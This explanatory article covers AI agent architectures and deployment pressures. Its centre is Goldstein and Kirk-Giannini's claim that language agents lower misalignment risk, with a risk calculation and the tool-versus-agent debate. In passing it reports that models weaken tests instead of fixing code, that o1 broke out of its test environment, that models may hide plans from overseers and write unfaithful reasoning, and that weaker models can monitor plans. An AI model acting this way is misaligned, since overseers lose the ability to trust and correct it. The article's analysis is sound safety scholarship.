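# Deployment pressure and the likely dominant architectures of advanced AI systems

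## What an AI architecture is and how agents are built

The architecture of an AI system is its design: the neural network at its core, the way developers train that network, and the software they put around it. Several different designs could lead to very capable AI, and they fail in different ways, so the most likely dangers depend partly on which designs developers build and customers adopt. A deployment pressure is any commercial, technical, legal or competitive force that pushes developers or customers toward some designs over others. The subject took its present form in 2023, when the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that such pressures favour "language agents" and that this lowers the risk of catastrophe.

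### Network, training and system

People in the field use "architecture" for any of these three levels, often without saying which. In research papers that introduce a new architecture, the term usually refers to the network. Firms that advertise their "agent architecture" usually mean the software, and may well rent the network from someone else.

Most large language models use a network called a transformer. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's numbers, and a second step transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these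 probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass and yields one new token.

Since the number of layers does not change, a single forward pass allows only so many consecutive steps of computation. A model can get past this limit by writing intermediate results as text, which then become input for the next pass. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Igniting Language Intelligence*, define this chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model generates on the way to an answer. In a simplified form of their notation, a model that answers a question x directly draws its answer y from p(y | x). With a chain of thought it first draws a text r from p(r | x), one token at a time, and then draws the answer from p(y | x, r), so that the answer depends on what the model has just written. In 2023 users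 often had to prompt for this with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step"; developers have since trained models to do it unprompted. Zhang and colleagues counted better interpretability among the benefits, while noting that nobody could yet fully characterise the computations behind an answer. (Some experimental networks gain extra steps by running the same layers several times before each token, a method known as recurrent depth, which leaves no text behind.)

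Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what a forward pass computes. The network first learns to predict text. For each position in a very large body of writing, it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The training procedure adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens), which is small when the network gives the right tokens high probabilities. Developers then usually tune the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output.

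Developers then apply outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. For a programming task, the reward might be 1 if the software's tests pass and 0 if they do not. In the pure form of this method, the reward depends only on the result, so the model's written reasoning can take any form that leads to a successful one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, attributes much of the skill of current agents to targeted training of this kind. It adds that such training suits software unusually well, because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to judge the work.

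A model on its own only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that passes text to the model, carries out the actions specified in its output, and returns the results. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the part that runs this loop and call the added tools, memory and planning modules a "scaffold". Most people don't make this distinction, and "harness" can cover both.

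An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions. A language agent is built around a large language model and stores its goals, plans and memories as text. This definition allows many different software designs. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compared eight families of agent software with ten older designs from cognitive science and found that the usual labels cover large differences. Depending on the product, "memory" may be a log of events, a searchable store or a library of reusable skills, and a "planner" may be a text generator or a rule for handing tasks to other agents.

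### One turn of the loop

Reid and colleagues describe a language agent's loop as three steps that repeat: plan, act and observe. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how this works inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Bolin's example is a request to add a diagram to a project's documentation, but the same process would handle a request to fix a failing test for date-handling code.

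Before the model produces anything, the harness and OpenAI's server assemble its context, the full text it works from. The context opens with a system message, a list of the available tools and general instructions for the model. Next is a note on permissions, which lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when it must ask before running a command. The rest consists of any standing instructions from the programmer, the name of the current folder and, finally, the request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

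The model's first output might contain reasoning that the error message would help, and a tool call, which is a structured request to run the tests. The harness, not the model, executes the command and adds both the call and its output to the context. The output might show that the code accepts 29 February 2027 as a valid date. The harness then queries the model again with this longer context, and the model requests to see the relevant file. In the next two rounds, the model requests an edit to the leap-year rule and then another run of the tests. For longer jobs, Codex also gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan.

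In the basic loop, the turn ends as soon as the model produces an ordinary message with no further tool call, such as a report that it has corrected the rule and the test now passes. Developers can add a separate check that the test passes, but without one, a mistaken report also ends the turn.

Only the edited file on the programmer's disk and the record of the conversation remain afterwards. The model's weights are unchanged. If the programmer writes again, the whole record goes back into the context, which creates two problems as the record grows. The first is the amount of computation. If each of n queries adds k tokens, the model has to process roughly kn²/2 tokens in total. Codex avoids most of this by reusing earlier computation wherever the beginning of the context has not changed, so the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to n. The second problem is space, since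 every model has a maximum context length and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Once the record passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represent the conversation so far.

An agent can store text that not everyone can read. Codex shows its user a summary of the model's reasoning but sends the reasoning itself in encrypted form, which OpenAI's servers decrypt. The shortened record also includes an encrypted item, which Bolin says preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The company that runs a language agent may therefore be able to read far more of it than the customer who uses it.

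### The same task without the loop, and without the language

A tool AI gives answers, predictions or advice and leaves people to take any action. For the same failing test, the programmer would paste the code and error message into a chat window and get back an explanation and a suggested correction. The programmer would decide whether to use the correction, then edit the file and run the test. If the test failed again, the programmer would have to paste in the new error.

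A tool AI and a language agent can use the same network. They differ at the level of the system, and a developer can turn one into the other by adding or removing a harness. Many designs in between are also possible. Reid and colleagues point out that a harness can include approval checkpoints, where a person must approve an action before it goes ahead. An agent works much like an adviser with a fast assistant if it needs approval for every command, but not if the checkpoints are switched off.

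Language agents are a recent kind of agent. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run in loops of action and observation, as Reid and colleagues note, and before about 2022 much of the research on learning agents concerned systems that used no language. Typical examples are the agents that learned to play Atari games in the 2010s. At each step, a network took in the image on the screen and output a value for each possible move. The designers supplied a reward function, which was code that returned a number such as the change in the score. Training adjusted the network's weights to raise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

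To fix the date test with such an agent, the designers would first have to specify what it observes (the contents of the file), what it can do (every permitted edit) and what earns a reward (a passing test). They would then train it over an enormous number of attempts. The goal would exist only as the reward function, which they could delete after training without changing the agent's behaviour. No text in the agent would state its aim, so an observer would have to infer it from what the agent does. Changing the aim would require a new reward function and more training, whereas a programmer can change a language agent's goal by typing another sentence.

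This contrast was sharper in 2023 than it is now, because developers train language agents with reinforcement learning too. Such an agent has a goal in its context, but it also has habits in its weights that the rewards have reinforced, and these can conflict with the goal. For example, a model rewarded whenever tests passed may have learned to weaken the test instead of repairing the code, and asking it to repair the code does not necessarily remove that tendency.

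### Dominant designs

The idea that an industry settles on one design comes from the innovation researchers William Abernathy and James Utterback, who developed it in the 1970s from the history of the car industry. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes a "fluid" phase in which a few firms sell crude, expensive and very different products, and neither makers nor buyers are sure what the product should do. As experience builds up, one design combines features that had appeared separately in earlier products and appeals to a broad class of users. Competitors have to copy it or leave the market. Firms then compete mainly on price, and they make only small changes to the product because production is built around one design and every change is costly. His examples include the sealed cooling unit in refrigerators and the standard diesel locomotive.

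Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman proposed a stricter test in 1990, which Murmann and Frenken (2006) quote in their review of the field, *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*. Under this test, a dominant design is a single configuration, or a narrow range of them, that takes more than 50% of new sales or installations and holds that share for at least four years. Anderson and Tushman held that people can recognise such a design only in retrospect. By this standard it is too early to say that coding agents have one, since OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex only in April 2025.

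The answer also depends on how closely one looks. Murmann and Frenken show that researchers have found dominant designs in whole products, subsystems and single components, and at different levels of detail. The internal combustion engine beat steam and electricity in cars by 1902, but the V-8, a type of combustion engine, became dominant only in the 1930s. Similarly, the transformer could be dominant among networks while the software around it was still in its fluid phase. Murmann and Frenken propose looking for the components that affect many functions of the product at once, since these are the hardest to change successfully. The network is a strong candidate in an AI system because training methods, chips and harnesses all have to work with it.

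They also classify explanations for why a design wins. It may be the best compromise between competing requirements. It may have gained an early lead that economies of scale then enlarged, or it may be more valuable to each user because others already use it. A firm's strategy can also decide the outcome, as when JVC licensed the VHS video format widely and beat Sony's Betamax, which had reached the market first. For complex and expensive systems such as nuclear power stations, negotiation between interested parties can matter more than the market. Only the first explanation implies that the winning design is good, and none implies that it is safe.

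The dominance of an AI design can be measured by its number of users, by its share of the computing power used to run AI systems, or by whether the most capable systems share it. Sales are a poor measure because one product may serve both a casual question and a week of automated work. A question to a chatbot may take one query to a model, while a single request to a coding agent can take hundreds, so a design with few users may still account for a large share of the computing. The most capable systems may use a different design from the one that leads on users or computing. Anderson and Tushman found that in the cement, glass and minicomputer industries, dominant designs lagged behind the technical frontier, and the breakthrough that opened a new era never became the dominant design. If AI follows that pattern, the systems that most people use will not be the ones that pose the newest dangers.

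The most capable general-purpose systems of late 2026 have much in common. Each is built around a large language model, in most cases some form of transformer, as far as outsiders can tell. Developers train the model first on text, then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results to improve its planning and tool use. The model writes out reasoning before it answers or acts. For longer work, it runs in a harness that supplies tools and manages the context, such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code or the open-source OpenClaw. Reid and colleagues name all three as harnesses that draw more capability out of their models. Developers also offer models of the same kind in a chat window, where they serve as tool AI.

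## The argument that language agents will dominate and lower the risk

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that people can keep control of language agents more easily than of other kinds of agent. They also expect developers and customers to choose language agents, largely for reasons unrelated to safety. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and the journal *AI & Society* published it online in August 2023.

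The argument covers only misalignment catastrophe, in which people lose control of an AI system. In 2024, Inchul Yum objected that agents that are easier to align are also easier to misuse. Kirk-Giannini pointed out in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that the earlier paper had explicitly set misuse aside.

### The agents they had in mind

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built it for *Generative Agents*, in the style of the computer game The Sims. Each character started with a paragraph about its job and relationships. A chat model, GPT-3.5, then produced everything the character did or said.

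A character's whole history would not fit into the model's context, so the software recorded everything the character observed as sentences in a log called the "memory stream". When the character had to act, the software retrieved the entries that scored best on relevance, recency and importance, and passed them to the model. It also prompted the model from time to time to draw general conclusions from the log, which Park and colleagues call reflection. For planning, the model outlined the day and broke the outline down into smaller and smaller actions, which it could revise if something unexpected happened. The conclusions and plans were also added to the log, so they affected what the character did later.

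In the best-known run, a user gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two days of game time, the characters passed on invitations, asked each other on dates to the party and turned up together at the right time. A developer of a conventional game would have had to script tens of characters to get the same result.

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters to test whether they were believable, and found that the answers became less believable when memory, reflection or planning was switched off. The most common errors were failing to retrieve a relevant memory, embellishing one, and speaking too formally. In a footnote, they compare the characters to those in Disney films and say they don't mean to suggest "genuine agency". The experiment is good evidence that software can keep an ordinary chat model to a coherent plan for a couple of simulated days,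 but little evidence of how such agents would compare with rivals at useful work.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini generalise from this design. In their account, the language model does most of the cognitive processing, while one or more files hold sentences that function as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. The surrounding program determines how each sentence is used, for instance by feeding the stored goals to the model whenever it has to write a plan. An observer can then explain the agent's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, as people ordinarily explain each other's. They add that their argument does not depend on the agent really having beliefs or desires. Their other examples are AutoGPT, BabyAGI and Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft.

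They also think this design could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. The design would need more ways to act, more memory and a model that reasons better, and they see no obstacle in principle to any of these.

### Three safety claims

The safety argument mainly compares language agents with agents that learn their behaviour from a reward function, such as the Atari players of the 2010s. A designer can easily write a reward function that rewards something other than the intended goal, a problem called reward misspecification. One team wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so the agent learned to flip the red brick over. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that earned points for hitting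 targets along the course kept circling a lagoon to hit the same ones. With a language agent, the designer can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model's common sense should rule out flipping the brick.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is right. An agent may do well in training by pursuing a goal that happens to coincide with the intended one, and the difference shows only when circumstances change. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that trained in a world with many locked chests and few keys. When it was moved to a world with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys for their own sake. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When its designers offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem, because its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered. A designer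 can tell a language agent which one matters. A language agent whose written goal is to open chests should stop collecting keys once it has enough.

They concede that very unfamiliar situations could still cause trouble. Their example is a language agent that runs a deep-sea mining vessel, out of contact with its owners, and meets an unknown, intelligent form of life. The agent might well carry on mining. They argue that a human crew might do the same, and that the agent would at least leave a readable account of its reasoning.

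The last problem is uninterpretability. A single unit in a neural network may respond to both dogs and cars, so looking inside the network often explains little. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example of an opaque agent is Gato, a single network that handles text, images and games and has no separate record of its goals. With a language agent, an overseer can read its goal and plan in its files. They accept that the model that writes the plan remains opaque, but they say that human brains are opaque too, and people still explain one another's actions by giving reasons. An overseer could also have a weaker AI system read every plan and stop the dangerous ones.

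All of this works best for the instruction itself, which is easier to write in English than as a formula. It applies less well to the model, which was also produced by training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own survey of the problems includes two examples from language models. The paper lists one under reward misspecification, where models trained on human ratings tended to adjust their answers to the user's likely views. It lists the other under goal misgeneralization, where InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to answer harmless questions helpfully, explained how to steal without getting caught. The safety claims therefore need the further premise that such faults in the model do not carry over to the agent built on it.

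### Four reasons to expect wide deployment

The forecast takes up one paragraph of the paper. The first reason given is that language agents can do more than rival designs because they add planning and long-term, goal-directed behaviour to existing models. The evidence is Voyager's success in Minecraft, which is weak support for a claim about the whole market. The two philosophers recognise that the same reasoning would favour any other design that became more capable. They expect language agents to struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and say that if reinforcement learning agents do better, money will go to those instead. They suggest combining a planner that works in language with modules that learn narrow skills by reinforcement. Developers now train language agents by reinforcement too, so the two designs that the forecast treats as competitors have partly merged.

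Language agents are also easier to use than agents that need a new reward function for every task, because people can give them instructions in ordinary language. Chatbots share this advantage, so it does not help predict whether customers will prefer agents to tool AI.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that governments, companies and consumers all prefer systems that people can understand, which creates pressure toward language agents that is independent of performance. This pressure could keep language agents ahead even if a less readable design worked slightly better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence on how much performance buyers would give up for readability. Buyers might also be satisfied with an explanation that reads well but is wrong.

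Finally, they expect the safety benefits to attract investment in language agents. This depends on investors caring about safety and on the safety claims being true, or at least widely believed. The argument is also partly a recommendation, since they urge researchers to put additional effort into language agents rather than into reinforcement learning agents or larger language models that might develop goals unexpectedly. They allow that building no agents at all may be safer still, but their advice assumes that people will build them anyway.

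Cost does not appear among the four reasons, nor does the possibility that a design wins because it had an early lead.

### The calculation

To quantify the argument, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's (2021) report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the danger down into six premises. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He put 65% on powerful planning systems becoming feasible by 2070 and 80% on strong incentives to build them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave out these two premises because they are interested in the risk once AGI exists, and they work with the other four. In the table, "seeking power" means gaining or keeping power over people in ways nobody intended.

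| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Large revision | Modest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that do not seek power are much harder to build than ones that do | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet situations in which they seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
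| **Product** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

They judge that language agents lower the first and third of these probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". The large revision divides the first and third by ten and halves the second, while the modest one cuts the first and third by 50% and the second by 25%. The first and second probabilities fall because a designer can state goals and constraints in plain language. The third falls because overseers can read a power-seeking agent's plans and disable it.

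The large revision cuts the risk by a factor of 200 and the modest one by a factor of about five. Elsewhere, the paper describes the reduction as roughly tenfold, which would leave a risk of about 1%.

Carlsmith's warnings about his own figures also apply here. His overall estimate of 5% by 2070 ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for each premise. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. If his probabilities for the first two premises are unchanged, the risk given that both are true would now be above 19%, about twice the starting point in the table (this calculation appears in neither paper).

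He also warned that people who multiply a chain of probabilities find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. The large revision may be an example of this. If systems that do not seek power turn out to be much harder to build, even though designers can write goals in English, then written goals must have failed to control behaviour as expected, which is a reason to trust written plans less too. If the later two reductions disappeared in that case, the product would be 0.04 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 1%, which is 20 times the published figure.

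### How much depends on deployment

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their revised probabilities already reflect both how safe they think language agents are and how likely they think wide deployment is. The paper does not separate the two, but a simple calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how much the revised probabilities depend on the deployment forecast.

Let s be the probability that language agents become the dominant design, and suppose that the risk stays at 10% if another design wins. Even if language agents were perfectly safe, the overall risk would be (1 − s) × 10%. Lowering it to 1.9% therefore requires an s of about 81%, lowering it tenfold to 1% requires 90%, and lowering it to 0.05% requires at least 99.5%. One could defend 81% as a confident forecast, but the four reasons are far too weak to support 99.5%.

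A more charitable reading takes 0.05% as the risk in a world where language agents have already won. The overall risk is then s × 0.05% + (1 − s) × 10%:

| Probability that language agents dominate (s) | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 5.0% |
| 0.9 | about 1.05% |
| 0.99 | about 0.15% |

Even at s = 0.99, about two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the 1% chance that another design dominates. At s = 0.9, that share rises to about 96%, so making language agents even safer would hardly change the total risk.

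The formula assumes that one design displaces all others, that 0.05% is right for language agents, and that Carlsmith's 10% is right for every other design. The first assumption is doubtful because Carlsmith's premise is about whether *some* deployed systems seek power. Language agents could do 99% of the world's AI work while a few systems of another kind caused the catastrophe, so s is not a market share. The formula may also be too pessimistic, since a world with many well-behaved language agents might be better at detecting and stopping the other systems.

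Doubts about the safety claims enter the calculation in the same way. Someone might be 95% sure that language agents will dominate and 80% sure that they are as safe as the large revision implies. If these judgements are independent, and the risk is 10% if either is wrong, s becomes 0.76 and the overall risk is about 2.4%.

### The model inside the agent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that an advanced model might develop goals of its own. They imagine a future "GPT-10" inside a language agent whose job is to organise a Valentine's Day party. The worry is that GPT-10 might write a plan that secretly serves some other purpose.

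Proponents of this argument think it would be very difficult for the underlying language model to steer an agent by giving misleading answers, because nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent, or how that agent works. It therefore has no reason to mislead and no way to predict how its answers would affect the agent's actions. Its weights also do not change while the agent runs, so to pursue a plan over several days, it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where overseers could read them.

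Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where a reader disputed the first part of this answer. Developers had already tuned GPT-4 and Claude by reinforcement learning, using ratings from people or another AI system, and had judged their behaviour on tasks much longer than predicting the next word. The reader argued that such training in effect teaches a model that it is the foundation for an agent. It also brings back goal misgeneralization, because the model can pick up habits in training that carry over badly to new situations.

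The two philosophers replied with a thought experiment about a model like GPT-4, which answers hundreds of thousands of users and forgets each exchange. Occasionally it receives a request from a language agent to rate the importance of some sentences, or to say how a person with certain beliefs and desires would act. To misuse the agent, the model would have to work out that the agent existed, form a plan for manipulating it, and store the plan somewhere the model could find again but observers could not.

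This is a fair description of Smallville, where the software sent the model small, separate questions. The reader instead expected developers to train special versions of their models to act as agents, and to describe the situation to them in the prompt. Agents of late 2026 are much closer to what the reader expected. For example, the tool list and permissions note in Codex's context make the model's situation plain. Codex also encrypts part of its record, so some overseers can no longer read the notes in an agent's memory.

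A reader raised the case of a model trained to act as an agent and then left to operate by itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that this was "quite different from a language agent". They were claiming that some ways of building a language agent are safer, even if others might not be. The reader then asked why anyone should expect the safer kind to prevail when the other kind might be more useful or profitable. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's last reply was that they had claimed a reduction in risk, not a guarantee of safety, which leaves the reader's question open.

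Much of the disagreement stems from how broadly people define "language agent". If the term covers any agent that has a language model at its core and stores its goals and plans as text, the forecast has done well, but many of these agents have had the training that the reader worried about. If it covers only agents like those in Smallville, the safety claims are much stronger and the forecast is much weaker. The calculation works only if language agents are both very safe and very likely to dominate under the same definition.

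Another doubt was whether a model's written reasoning is reliable. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt hinted at an answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. A language agent might rationalise its choices in the same way when it writes a plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the prompts inside a language agent would not be biased, and that GPT-4 had not made the error when they tried similar prompts on it, though they do not say how many they tried. Their first reply may hold in a closed simulation, but an agent that reads emails, web pages and a user's guesses about what has gone wrong will meet slanted text all the time.

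They also proposed that developers keep the underlying model at about the level of GPT-4 and improve the agent's memory, tools and speed instead. GPT-4 could grade every plan for danger and block those that failed, or the agent could act only when ten copies of the model recommended the same plan. Developers have not kept their models at that level. A second model could still check a stronger model's plans, provided that the plans accurately state what the agent intends to do.

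### What the evidence can test

The paper predates most of the agents now in use, and many of its claims can be checked against them:

- Agents that plan in language do better at long tasks than agents of other designs, and they do so because of the software around the model.
- Customers adopt agents because they can give them instructions in ordinary language, and do not stop at tools that only advise.
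- Governments, companies and consumers favour systems they can understand, even when a more opaque system performs better.
- Safety benefits attract investment to designs with readable plans.
- An agent's behaviour follows its written goal, and habits from the model's training rarely override it.
- The plans and reasoning that an agent writes down show what it is going to do and why, clearly enough for a weaker AI system to catch the dangerous cases.
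- The underlying model does not recognise that it is running an agent, and cannot carry a hidden plan from one query to the next.
- No less readable design becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe from a small share of the market.

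## Why systems that act tend to displace systems that advise

The usual explanation for the appeal of agents is economic, since chatbots are just as easy to instruct. Customers want a task done, and a system that only advises leaves them to do part of it. Researchers have argued since 2012 about whether this is enough to push advisory systems out of the market. The answer affects risk because people who have to carry out an advisory system's plans can refuse to do so.

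### Karnofsky's proposal and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in 2012 as part of a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and wanted to make that agent friendly. The discussion post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument with some early replies. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ask for another. Karnofsky described such programs as having two steps. The first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The second summarises the result for the user if the program is a tool, or carries out the action if it is an agent. He thought that nearly all existing software allowed programmers to separate the two steps and choose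 either version of the second.

He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He thought it would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, since nothing in its instructions would give it a reason to mislead anyone. Some people had already told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of friendliness either. He thought the sensible response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

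Several critics pointed out that a capable tool is nearly an agent, since replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan" is a small change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, also disputed the claim about existing software. He argued that people notice only the programs that make suggestions and overlook those that act without human approval, such as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. He doubted that reading a plan would give much protection, because the full reason for a chess computer's move may be a search through billions of positions, and people cannot tell by inspecting a DNA sequence whether it will produce the promised protein.

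*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same discussion site, adds that the best plan for almost any goal will involve turning the tool into an agent, since the tool is one of the most capable resources its owner has. Commenters objected that a tool told to do one finite task and stop would have no lasting goal. The reply was that a tool that stops after suggesting a plan could still suggest any plan. The economic version of this argument doesn't require the tool to have motives, because its owner can also conclude that the best plan is to turn it into an agent.

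Events have partly matched what each side expected. General-purpose AI reached the public mainly as a tool, in the form of chatbots. Developers then turned the same models into agents by adding a harness, as Karnofsky's critics expected. At least one programmer had connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of getting access to it in 2020.

### The person as the slowest step

The best-known case against tool AI is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern Branwen. Gwern claims that agents do better in the market than tools and also learn better.

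The market claim relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person's work takes up a share h of a task's total time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster, which can never exceed 1/h. Gwern's example is a share-trading program in which human oversight causes half the delay. However much the program improves, the whole process can become at most twice as fast.

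The pressure to remove the person grows as the AI improves. If a model takes nine minutes to write a piece of code and a programmer takes one minute to review it, skipping the review would save 10% of the time. If the model becomes ten times faster, its part takes 54 seconds while the review still takes a minute, so skipping the review would save more than half the time.

The reviewer may also contribute less over time, since people who rely on a machine can lose the skill they need to correct it. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they mainly picked from moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, decided more and more games.

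A buyer can weigh these effects against the benefits of review. Let q be the chance that the AI makes a serious error in a task, c the chance that a reviewer catches it, L the loss the error would cause, and w the cost of the review, including the delay. Review is worthwhile when q × c × L exceeds w. Better AI lowers q, loss of skill lowers c, and faster AI raises the cost of waiting, but L may rise as people hand over more important tasks. Agents should therefore take over first where errors are easy to find and reverse, as in much of software, and advice should last longest where a mistake could kill someone or lose a lawsuit. The spread of coding agents fits this prediction, as does the fact that airliners still carry pilots long after the invention of the autopilot. Gwern says "the pressure will always be there," while accepting that regulation, unusual cases and fear of rare disasters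 may slow agents down.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who credits Gwern's essay with inspiring his views, goes further and claims that once human-level agents are possible, they will beat people working with tools in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. If he is right, systems that only advise will not survive on their merits in any of these competitions. No one can test the claim properly until such agents exist. It also applies only where agents are allowed to compete, and a law requiring a human doctor to sign prescriptions, for example, would stop them from prescribing on their own.

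### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's second, less intuitive claim is that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. An agent can also choose what to learn from, which may greatly reduce the amount of data it needs.

A simple case is finding the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". A learner given random labelled examples needs a number proportional to 1/ε to locate the point within ε, or roughly 1,000 for an accuracy of 0.001. A learner that chooses its examples can halve the remaining interval each time by asking about its middle, so it needs about log₂(1/ε) examples, or 10. Gwern cites a result of this kind and gives the Go program AlphaGo as a practical case. AlphaGo's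 network first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in the collection.

However, many of the "actions" in the essay happen inside the computer. They include selecting which parts of an input a network weights most heavily, how long it computes, and which settings to test in the next training run. A developer can use all of these and still sell a product that only gives advice. The argument therefore explains why developers would train models by reinforcement much better than it explains why customers would let those models act unsupervised.

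Prediction has also worked better for language models than the essay suggested. These models acquired most of their broad knowledge from a fixed body of text, which is how Gwern says a tool learns. Some critics conclude that most of an agent's intellectual ability comes from a large predictive model, with fairly little added to make it an agent. Gwern counters that text written by people records agents making decisions, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate agents. Developers now use models trained by reinforcement learning in chatbots as well as agents, so a customer who buys only advice may be getting it from a model trained to act.

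### Carlsmith's three incentives

Carlsmith asks the slightly different question of whether developers will have strong incentives to build systems that plan using a broad understanding of the world, including of what those systems could do with more power. A system that only answers questions can count, for example if it plans which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. A system that can't act may therefore still do the kind of planning that worries him.

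Carlsmith gives most weight to usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all involve predicting the results of possible actions and choosing between them, and an AI that could not do this would be much less useful. He next considers the available techniques. Even if a task needs no planning, the cheapest way to automate it may be to train a general planner and then adapt it. He compares this to a market in which the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, so manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even though buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Finally, planning might emerge as a by-product when developers optimise a system for something else, such as predicting text, and they might not be able to tell.

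Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that planning systems are uniquely useful. Translation and protein classification do not seem to need this sort of planning, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. People have often wrongly predicted that an AI would need some human ability to do a task. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage with much less understanding of their surroundings than one might have expected. He says it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

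The argument from usefulness predicts that developers will sell systems for long, open-ended tasks, as they now do with coding agents. The argument from techniques has proved at least as accurate, since developers train one general model and adapt it to many jobs. Carlsmith had already noted that training on internet text is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its own situation.

The evidence that agency arises as a by-product of training is harder to interpret. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to solve hard problems, so one would expect some persistence.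 The supplement also says that developers are deliberately making AI more agentic because users want it, which would be enough to explain the market even if agency never arose as a by-product.

### Services with limits, and a scientist without goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to be a growing collection of services rather than a single mind that pursues goals. Each service does a particular kind of work, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, within limits on time and resources. One of these services could develop new ones, so AI could improve quickly without any system that rewrites itself in pursuit of its own aims. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex blog post about the report, presents this as the possibility that future AI will look a lot like current AI, but better.

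The economic case for services is strong. A company that orders a bridge design wants the drawings on time and within budget, and it gains nothing from a system that keeps pursuing the goal of building bridges afterwards. A limited product is also easier to test, price and insure. Drexler argues that slow human oversight need not delay the work much, because people can set the aims and review the important results without approving every step. If he is right, customers can have nearly all the speed of an agent without giving an AI any open-ended goal.

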